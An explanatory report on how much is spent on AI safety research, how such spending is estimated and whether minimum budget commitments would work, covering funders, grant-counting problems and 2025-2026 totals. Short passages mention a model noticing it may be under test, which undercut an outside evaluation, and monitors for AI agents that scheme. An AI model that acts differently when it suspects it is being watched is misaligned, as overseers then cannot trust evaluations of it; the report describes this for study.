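# Funding for AI safety research: how much is spent, and whether minimum budget commitments work

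## What AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from a person who misuses a system, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or from a system that acts in ways its developers did not intend. Foundations, governments, AI companies and universities pay for this work. According to rough figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), philanthropic funders alone gave hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give more than a billion in 2026.

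AI companies spend far more on making their systems more capable than on safety research. This gap is why people propose minimum commitments, which are promises or legal duties to spend at least a stated sum or share on safety research. Anyone writing or checking such a commitment needs to know what counts as safety research, and people in the field disagree about that.

### The areas of research

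Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured" in *Safetywashing*, and the differing scopes of two recent overviews of the field support that view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers technical work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", including protection against misuse and ways for society to recover from incidents. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), a yearly catalogue of projects, covers technical work intended to keep future systems from having large unintended effects on the world, but excludes work on misuse. Both leave out policy research.

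In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. Compared with models that had received safeguards only after training, this model was more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material. The project is safety research under the Singapore definition. It fits Arb Research's definition awkwardly because the worry is mostly about human misuse, although the catalogue has an entry for methods that erase dangerous knowledge from models.

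Alignment research is the part of the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Scientists cannot yet tell what goals a model has, if it has any, so most of this research deals with behaviour. One example in Arb Research's catalogue is inoculation prompting. A model that learns one mild bad habit in training may become more inclined to misbehave in general. To prevent this, researchers add an instruction during training that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction when the model goes into use. They hope the model will show the habit only when given that instruction.

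Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers have looked inside language models for patterns of activity that differ between true and false statements. If a model presents a statement as true while its internal activity matches the pattern for false ones, the error looks like dishonesty rather than ignorance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest also using interpretability to check whether a model's written reasoning matches the computation that produced its answer. Safety is not every researcher's motive. Some want to deploy AI systems safely, while others want a complete science of neural networks, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023).

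Evaluations are systematic tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how easily someone can break its safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Casper and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Testing models that can recognise tests is now a research problem in itself.

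Capability research is meant to improve what AI systems can do, whatever its effect on safety. One example is inference-time scaling, in which developers let a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Such gains can help or harm safety, because a more capable system makes fewer random mistakes but is also more dangerous if misused. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore proposed a relative standard, under which safety research should improve safety by more than it improves capability.

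### Two borderline cases

After its first round of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers correct this largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training rewards the model for the kind of answers they preferred. All the leading AI companies use RLHF, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's statement that it used the technique to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". If alignment means that a system does what people intend, then teaching a model to follow instructions is alignment research almost by definition, and Arb Research explicitly counts it as such.

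But instruction-following is also what customers pay for. Ren and colleagues tried to measure how much matching human preferences overlaps with general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests into one score per model, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on two tests of how well answers match human preferences. The rankings were mostly similar, with correlations of 0.79 for one preference test and 0.62 for the other (1 would mean identical rankings). The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure preference tests are hard to distinguish from capability tests.

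That result covers two tests and the chat models of 2024, and human feedback may also prevent harms that neither test detects. Still, the result makes it hard for a company to cite better scores of this sort as proof of safety work. Some researchers in the area acknowledge the overlap between safety and capability. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialists' feedback, acknowledges that work motivated by safety may also add to capability, and its appendix checklist lists "executing clear instructions" as a general capability.

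Whether work is labelled safety research can also change over time. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, says RLHF "won and dissolved into mainstream ML" (machine learning). A safety team did this work as research some years ago, and it is now a routine stage of building a product.

Many people do work that may or may not count as safety research. Arb Research estimates that the company teams that refine models after their first training make up more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", where one full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year. It estimates 10 to 50 for research on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. The decision whether to count the first group therefore determines most of the total.

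Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model privately, switch off the developer's filters and retrain it for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues therefore list poor cybersecurity as a factor that raises risk. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), mentions information security for advanced models as a relevant and perhaps neglected subject for the training programmes it supports.

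But weights are also among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and a company with no interest in safety would still guard them from competitors. Much of the cost is for access controls and secure buildings, which are hardly research. Arb Research leave high-security data centres out of their catalogue. A commitment could count research on new methods of protection and exclude the ordinary cost of guarding the weights, but it would have to say so explicitly. Otherwise a company could count its whole security budget towards the commitment.

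### Who pays, and how the money reaches a researcher

Foundations and individual donors are the most visible funders because many of them publish their grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In early 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to grant roughly $40 million over five months (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Applicants first submitted a 300-word statement. A professor's grant would normally go to her university, which would keep part of it for overheads and use the rest to pay her students and research staff. The funder finds most of its grantees through its own research rather than open calls, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

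Other donors use an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving plans for wealthy people. It directs most of its money by recommending grants to these donors, though it also runs its own funds.

Some money is regranted, meaning that one funder gives it to a second fund or organisation, which then chooses the final recipients. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began to make small grants of its own in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, makes some grants through Manifund, an open platform where individual "regrantors" decide independently where money goes. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, gets its first money from Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that is itself funded by donations. A donor may use regranting to reach people a large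 foundation would never meet, or to get a decision within days. Regranting also makes it easy to count the same money twice. If a foundation gives $1 million to a fund and the fund passes on $900,000, their published grant lists add up to $1.9 million, but researchers have received $900,000.

Governments fund AI safety research by employing researchers directly, in bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and by making grants to outside researchers. The institute's Alignment Project has a fund of over £27 million and makes grants of up to £1 million, occasionally more. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business), and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

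AI companies fund their own safety research with money from investors and customers. Managers assign staff and computing power to a safety team, and the researchers draw salaries, so no grant appears in any database. Outsiders can sometimes see the teams. Arb Research lists 13 at Anthropic, including one on interpretability and one on the model's character. It describes safety at Meta as "integrated into" capability research, though it also lists an alignment team at FAIR, one of Meta's research laboratories. Outsiders can hardly estimate the cost of safety work that is mixed into capability research. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that makes grants like any other foundation, but its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI.

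Universities pay for AI safety research too, which is easy to overlook because they so often appear as recipients. A professor who spends a third of her time on alignment usually draws her salary from the university's general income (tuition fees, public funding and endowment), and nobody announces that third as a safety grant. Outside funders add to this. Open Philanthropy's call, for example, offered start-up packages for academics, which help a new professor set up a research group.

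Independent nonprofits commonly combine several of these sources. The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, described doing so in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

### What the money buys

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), a call for proposals on cooperation among AI systems, gives a typical list of costs: research staff, software, computing power, travel and publication. Projects may last up to two years. The foundation does not pay for teaching, so if a grantee also lectures, the university pays that part of the salary.

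The compute a project needs depends on its research question. With modest equipment, a researcher can search a small model for signs of what it represents as true. Research on filtering the data for a model's initial training needs more compute, because each serious test of a filter requires training a model again. Casper and colleagues describe such experiments as expensive and slow to give feedback.

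Of the things safety researchers need, money buys access to models least reliably. Anyone can pay to send prompts to a company's model through an API, which connects the researcher's software to the model, and this is enough for many evaluations. Interpretability researchers need the model's weights. Those outside the big companies therefore work mostly on models whose weights are free to download, which Casper and colleagues estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the skill. A company employee may have the newest model and the machines to study it as part of the job, so the same salary can pay for quite different research depending on where the researcher works.

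Overheads are the shared costs of running an institution, such as buildings and administration. The Cooperative AI Foundation caps them at 10 per cent of direct costs, so an award of £110,000 can include at most £10,000 for overheads. If a university's actual overheads are higher, it pays the difference and so part-funds the project.

### From a commitment to lower risk

The argument for a minimum commitment is that it raises spending, the extra spending pays for more researchers and compute, these produce more research, and the research lowers the risk of serious harm. The effects multiply, so a weak effect at any step limits how much the commitment can lower the risk.

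Suppose a company promises $2 million a year. If half of that pays for existing work that it has relabelled as safety research, the promise adds $1 million. The addition is smaller still if other funders respond by moving their money elsewhere, which economists call crowding out. If they don't, but a quarter of the $1 million goes on higher pay for people already in the field, $750,000 is left for additional researchers and compute. How much research this produces depends on the people available, who can supervise them and which models they can study.

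The last link is the hardest to measure. Safety research can have side effects that work against its purpose. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a method of training from human feedback, acknowledges that such methods could add to the hype around chatbots and speed up investment in them. Even a good method doesn't reduce risk until developers use it. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt those methods.

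## How spending on AI safety is estimated

Nobody keeps a central record of what the world spends on AI safety research, so every published total is an estimate. For foundations, estimators mostly use the grant-sum method, adding up the grants that funders publish. AI companies publish no such lists for their own teams, so estimators use the headcount method, multiplying the number of safety researchers by the full cost of employing each one. Stephen McAleese combined the two methods in a 2023 overview, which he later extended to 2024.

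### Adding up grants

People who estimate AI safety spending first decide which funders to include and what counts as AI safety research. They pick out the relevant grants from each funder's published list and assign each one to a year. Then they subtract any money that passed from one included funder to another and add up the rest. They may also add a guess for donors who publish nothing.

Picking out the relevant grants takes judgement, because many funders support several subjects. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, also pays for work on pandemics. It granted $6.67 million in 2023, and McAleese estimated that about two-thirds of its grants, worth $4.3 million, related to AI safety. Large grants need the most care, because misclassifying one can distort a year's figure more than overlooking a dozen small ones. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 but its average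 was $1.67 million, so a few very large awards make up much of its total.

The year a grant is assigned to matters just as much. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Counting the whole award in 2021 adds $11 million to that year and nothing to the next four, while spreading it evenly adds $2.2 million to each year. Open Philanthropy's annual totals fluctuate partly because of how multi-year grants are counted, even when its grantees spend at a steady rate.

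Estimates handle year-to-year jumps in grant totals in different ways. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) bases its 2019 figure mainly on the average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019. Averaging removes the jumps, but it probably understates the latest year in a growing field. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) instead tries to count money in the year when the work happened. For a round of research grants that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded in 2015, it assumes that recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later, partly because money takes months to pass through a university's administration.

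The timing problem can be extreme for gifts to organisations. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million. McAleese sensibly left it out of his totals because the institute had not yet spent it on research. The gift was about twice the total of all the AI safety grants he found in Open Philanthropy's history, so including it would have made spending in 2021 look enormous.

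The correction for regranted money can be large. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 45 per cent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, so simply adding the two funders' grant lists counts much of the fund's money twice. McAleese avoided this by removing Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund.

Double counting is harder to spot when a private funder contributes to a public programme. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese counted the programme as $10 million of academic funding in 2023. Unless he deducted Open Philanthropy's share elsewhere, he probably counted about $2.5 million of that twice.

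Other grants appear on public lists late or not at all. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022) report in *Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund distributed about $2.08 million to 34 grantees in a round in the second half of 2021. Two grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants. The managers also referred two grants worth $110,000 to private funders, and approved three worth $102,000 that later fell through. An estimate based on approvals would therefore have been about 5 per cent too high, while one based on the fund's payments would have missed the private grants. The report appeared in August 2022, too late for a 2021 total compiled at the start of 2022.

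### The FTX Future Fund

The largest known gap between promises and payments came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, according to Fortune (2022). It soon reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with roughly another $25 million likely to follow. By 1 September it reported $160 million in awards. On 10 November five senior officials resigned, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

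None of these totals measures spending on AI safety, because the fund also supported other causes. For example, it awarded $10 million to HelixNano, a start-up developing a Covid vaccine. The $132 million also includes investments. McAleese used the fund's database to estimate that it awarded about $32 million for AI safety from February to August 2022. He left out later awards because recipients might have to return money they received in the three months before the bankruptcy. He warned that his estimate could be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the grants he counted.

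When a funder that pays in instalments fails, it will probably have paid out less than it awarded. ProPublica, a news organisation, had a multi-year grant from a related foundation, Building a Stronger Future. Fortune reported that after the collapse the remaining payments, due in April 2023 and April 2024, were on hold. ProPublica does not research AI safety, but an AI safety group with the same kind of grant would have had the same problem, and a tally by award date would still include the full grant. Someone posting online after the collapse guessed that the Future Fund had paid about $100 million of the $190 million it had pledged across all its causes, but this is weak evidence because the person had no access to the fund's payment records.

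Grants that replace lost funding can cause the same work to be counted twice. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to support career transitions for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. Some of these people may appear on the Future Fund's list for a grant they never fully received and again in Open Philanthropy's total for the replacement. The sum is small, but it shows why estimators should check payments as well as awards when a major funder closes.

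### Counting researchers

The headcount method uses a team size, a typical salary and an overhead multiplier. The multiplier raises the salary figure to cover the employer's other costs, such as payroll taxes, health insurance, offices, travel and compute.

Team size is hard to establish because job titles do not reliably show who works on safety. Benjamin Hilton faced this problem in 2022 when he estimated how many people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risks from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. He started from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and judged what proportion of each organisation's listed staff did relevant work. He estimated about 300 people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. The database could omit people, list some twice or include others who had left the field. At an illustrative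 annual cost of $200,000 per person, his interval corresponds to spending of $20 million to $300 million a year.

Hilton excluded people still training for the field, but he was less sure whether to count the operations staff of AI safety organisations. The multiplier should depend on who is counted. If the count includes only researchers, the multiplier has to cover the salaries of operations staff as well as taxes, benefits and offices.

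McAleese based his multiplier on the tax returns of two research nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times at Redwood Research. He chose two as a rule of thumb. The gap between the two ratios suggests that no single multiplier suits every organisation, and neither ratio may be a good guide to a large AI company.

Compute is the main problem with applying a nonprofit's multiplier to a company. The multiplier includes only the compute that a nonprofit buys, but a company's safety researchers may use far more on their employer's own machines. McAleese thought his company estimate was probably too low for this reason.

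### McAleese's company estimate

McAleese applied the method to four companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller start-up Conjecture. He estimated that they spent a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

| Company | Safety researchers | Median salary | Cost per head | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
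| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

Using the midpoint of each team-size range roughly reproduces the total. The midpoints are 12.5 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, 25 at Anthropic and 10 at Conjecture. Multiplying these by McAleese's costs per head gives $30.5 million, about half of it for Anthropic.

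Adding the low ends of the four companies' ranges gives about $12 million and adding the high ends gives about $73 million, but McAleese's range for the total is much narrower. He used Guesstimate, a tool that repeats a calculation many times with random values from each range. The values for all four companies are rarely near the low end in the same run, so high and low errors partly cancel.

The errors cancel only if they are independent, and here they probably aren't. Every row uses the same multiplier of two. If Redwood's 3.3 is closer to the truth for all four companies, the middle team sizes give about $55 million, slightly above the top of McAleese's range. A mistake about who counts as a safety researcher could also shift every row in the same direction. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than $19 million to $54 million.

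The Anthropic row also has a small inconsistency. Twice the median salary of $360,000 is $720,000, but the table has $600,000. The next table recalculates the row under different assumptions. The first keeps McAleese's cost per head, and the rest use the $360,000 salary.

| Assumption for Anthropic | Researchers | Cost per head | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's cost per head, middle team size | 25 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
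| Multiplier of 2 | 25 | $720,000 | $18.0 million |
| MIRI's multiplier, smallest team | 10 | $576,000 | $5.8 million |
| Redwood's multiplier, largest team | 40 | $1,188,000 | $47.5 million |
| Multiplier of 2, plus $500,000 of compute each | 25 | $1,220,000 | $30.5 million |
| Multiplier of 2, half of all staff | 82 | $720,000 | $59.0 million |

McAleese's own range of team sizes and his two nonprofit multipliers give results that differ by up to a factor of eight. The $500,000 for compute is illustrative, but it raises the estimate as much as another 17 researchers would. In the last row, half of Anthropic's 164 employees count as safety researchers. With that change in definition, the figure for Anthropic alone exceeds the top of the range for all four companies.

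Counting the 500 or more full-time equivalents who refine models after their initial training would change the estimate even more. At $600,000 each, they would cost at least $300 million a year, more than nine times McAleese's total. Arb Research's count of these staff covers a later year and a wider set of companies than McAleese's total, so the two do not conflict.

McAleese's estimate also leaves out safety work at companies other than these four. Adding it to a grant total can count some money twice. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included $245,000 to Conjecture for a training programme, and any Conjecture staff paid from that grant would also be in McAleese's headcount.

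Neither method works well for universities, because the salaried time professors spend on AI safety doesn't appear in grant lists or company headcounts. McAleese calculated a lower bound of $220,000 a year for the academic contribution, counting only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. His upper bound, which included other academics, was $64 million. He chose about $1 million as a cautious best guess, before adding the National Science Foundation's programme. The bounds are almost 300 times apart, and the choice between them depends mostly on what counts as safety research.

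### Estimates from 2014 to 2023

The historical estimates differ in scope and accounting rules, and some cover only one part of the field. They therefore don't form a single series, although people often quote them as if they did.

| Year | Estimate | Estimator | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Organisations and researchers working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent AI, including those in companies |
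| 2015 | $3.28 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast); often quoted as about $9 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | Same |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Donors connected to effective altruism |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord | Reducing risk from AI |
| 2020 | About $50 million | Hilton | Reducing the worst risks from AI |
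| 2023 | $46 million | McAleese | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants only |
| 2023 | $32 million | McAleese | Safety teams at four companies |

Recorded spending across the field was close to $2 million in 2014, the earliest year, so a single commitment of $2 million a year would have exceeded it. Almost all the work that year took place at two organisations, MIRI, with a budget of $950,000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with $800,000. The total nearly doubled in 2015, mostly because MIRI grew and researchers at companies began to take part, and doubled again in 2016.

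In February 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism forecast that AI safety spending that year would be $10.5 million, which it called "a very loose guess". McAleese cites the same work for a figure of about $9 million. The forecast's individual budget items add up to roughly $10.1 million, including a guessed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran training in reasoning. Without that item the sum is $9.1 million, which may explain McAleese's lower figure. Neither figure is based on a full year of observed spending.

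The four figures for 2014 to 2017 are comparable because one author produced them using the same rules. They cover strategy and outreach as well as technical research, but leave out mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification (proving that software meets its specification), even where the results might help make AI safe.

The 80,000 Hours figure of $40 million for 2019 isn't comparable with that series, so it doesn't show that spending quadrupled in two years. It averages grants over a period that includes 2017, then adds part of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors. It counts money awarded rather than work done, excludes donors who don't identify with effective altruism, and doesn't estimate what companies spent on their own teams. Spending surely grew between the two estimates, but they can't be used to calculate by how much.

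Ord, a philosopher, gave his range of $10 million to $50 million in his book *The Precipice*. The $40 million for 2019 is within that range, and Hilton's figure for 2020 is at its upper end. This agreement supports the order of magnitude, but it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because a few funders supplied most of the known money and all three estimators probably used some of the same information.

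The $46 million for 2023 covers only Open Philanthropy, so a fairer comparison with the $40 million for 2019 adds other large philanthropic funders. McAleese put 2023 AI safety grants at about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. With Open Philanthropy's grants, the total is about $80 million, less any remaining overlap, which suggests that philanthropic funding roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023. This is only a loose estimate, because both figures are based on awards and the 2019 figure is an average while the 2023 figure covers a single year.

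Company spending can be compared over a longer period because the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 estimate also used a headcount for it. That estimate assumed $300,000 per company researcher, including overheads and compute, which gave a combined $1.6 million for DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain (then a separate laboratory) in 2016. McAleese's figure for 2023 is $32 million, 20 times as much. Part of the increase came from a higher cost per researcher, at $400,000 to $600,000 in the three largest companies. The 2017 author had already noticed that when a lightly funded nonprofit researcher moved to OpenAI, the estimated cost of that person's work rose roughly tenfold, though the amount of research might hardly change.

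## What foundations and governments spend

Thirteen private funders gave roughly $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both figures are totals of entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which Manifund publishes and last updated on 1 November 2026. The totals include policy work and training as well as research, and many entries are best guesses from public information. The UK-led Alignment Project, which combines government and private money, has awarded about £27 million in research grants.

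### The main private funders

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from the German technology investor Jan Beckers. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
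|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A target; over 60 raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended in its main round |
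| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 | Estimate from a pledge over several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Extrapolation from ten months |
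| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left by its predecessor |
| **Total** | **about 566** | **about 1,852** | |

The 2025 column is more reliable than the 2026 one but is probably incomplete. For example, Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025.

Most figures in the 2026 column are plans, and some are weak evidence. Longview stated an aim of $200 million in its hiring material, but in its latest statement it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic plans to give at most $100 million across all its causes, so its AI safety grants will presumably total less.

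The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million figure is also uncertain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for its "AI resilience" programme, which covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effect on young people as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. The foundation also has a larger goal of investing $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, but it counts approved agreements towards that total. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million.

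Funders' forecasts have been too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and then recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons first expected a round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million.

By the start of November, funders had recorded or announced about $606 million for 2026, not counting plans or forecasts. That is more than they committed in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's public lists show about $287 million in AI-related grants, and three large grants missing from those lists add at least $240 million. The rest comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations and grants made by BlueDot and Manifund.

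### Overlaps and omissions

Some money appears in two rows because it was regranted. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years in 2025. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund set aside another $2.8 million when it closed, most of it for the first Lightcone Commons round.

Five of the funds mainly pass on other people's money: BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Transformative AI Fund. Removing all five to avoid double counting would lower the 2025 total to about $544 million and the 2026 total to about $1.74 billion. Double counting on this scale affects the totals much less than what each funder counts as AI safety.

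The table also omits many smaller donors. The Future of Life Institute gave $7.1 million in eight grants in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, runs an AI Safety Fund that started with a little over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million for projects such as monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming. The fund now appears to be winding down. Trace, a database Manifund launched in August 2026, lists more than 800 funders, though most must be much smaller than Coefficient Giving.

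Spending estimates based on announcements can include money that was never given. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, this seems not to have happened, and the fund's website no longer mentions it.

### How much of Coefficient Giving's increase is growth

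Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 per cent of the 2025 total, so its accounting matters more than any other funder's. It has published figures for its AI work under both a narrow and a wide definition. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) uses the narrow definition, which covers only technical AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses the wide one, which adds security and "fieldbuilding", meaning training people and supporting the organisations they work in.

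| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | no figure |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Manifund's count from two public grant lists | no figure | $409 million | $287 million so far |

The $46 million for 2024 happens to equal McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023, but he decided himself which grants to count, and the two figures may not cover the same things.

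Coefficient Giving's reported spending of $409 million for 2025 is almost nine times the $46 million for 2024, largely because the 2025 figure uses a wider definition. Technical AI safety grants grew 3.4 times and the wider category grew 2.1 times, so the change of definition accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6 to 4.3.

The rise in technical grants is still large, and Coefficient Giving attributes it partly to its 2025 call for proposals. It issued the call after concluding that more capable models made safety experiments easier, and that the field was now shorter of money and people than of promising research questions.

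Even the narrow category includes work that some people would not call safety research. Alexander Berger (2025), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the technical team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on tests of what AI agents can do. If his figure and the $46 million use the same accounting, more than half of that year's technical money went to measuring capabilities. There is a good case for including these tests, because governments and companies use some of them to check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with causing a pandemic.

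The wider category includes much more than research. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list journalism, public awareness, career advice and national policy among the kinds of work they value, though they have not funded all of it. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records an award of $11.5 million over two years from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund to a policy think tank.

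Manifund's $409 million is the sum of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally. The published grant lists for these funds keep changing. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the catastrophic risks fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. The lists also omit some grants. The main AI fund shows $324 million for 2025, less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed to only part of its AI work. Berger said one reason for such gaps is that the database generally excludes money that other donors give on Coefficient Giving's advice. In 2024 those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the funds Coefficient Giving raised or directed across all causes.

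The $157 million for technical work is 38 per cent of the $409 million. If the other twelve funders divided their money in the same proportion, technical AI safety research would have received about $220 million of the $566 million in 2025. This is a rough guess because Schmidt Sciences mostly supports academic research, while Macroscopic and Astralis lean towards policy. But it is a better starting point than $566 million for comparing philanthropy with a company's research budget.

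### The billion dollars expected in 2026

Coefficient Giving's staff have given slightly different accounts of their plan for 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its work on AI policy, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, plus more from other donors. Coefficient Giving's jobs page gives around $1 billion as the total for AI and biosecurity together. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million by September, so AI would get about $850 million or less if the jobs page is right. The September post, the latest of the three with a known date, counts biosecurity separately from the $1 billion.

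On that definition, commitments will nearly triple, from $351 million to over $1 billion. The rise is not due to a change in scope. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, it had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because its staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later.

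Two beliefs explain much of the change. Coefficient Giving's staff now think AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, so they want work done sooner. They also expect other donors to bring in large sums and want organisations to be ready to use the money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is more useful than the same grant in two years.

Grantees' yearly spending will rise by less than commitments. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Together these grants add $138 million to the year's commitments but pay for about $58 million of work a year if the recipients spend them evenly. The largest award, $160 million, or about 16 per cent of the expected $1 billion, went to Resolution,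 a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A new organisation is unlikely to be able to spend that much within months.

### Dependence on a few donors

Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away since it began, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The organisation is trying to rely less on them. In 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million across all causes, but that was still at most a fifth of its total.

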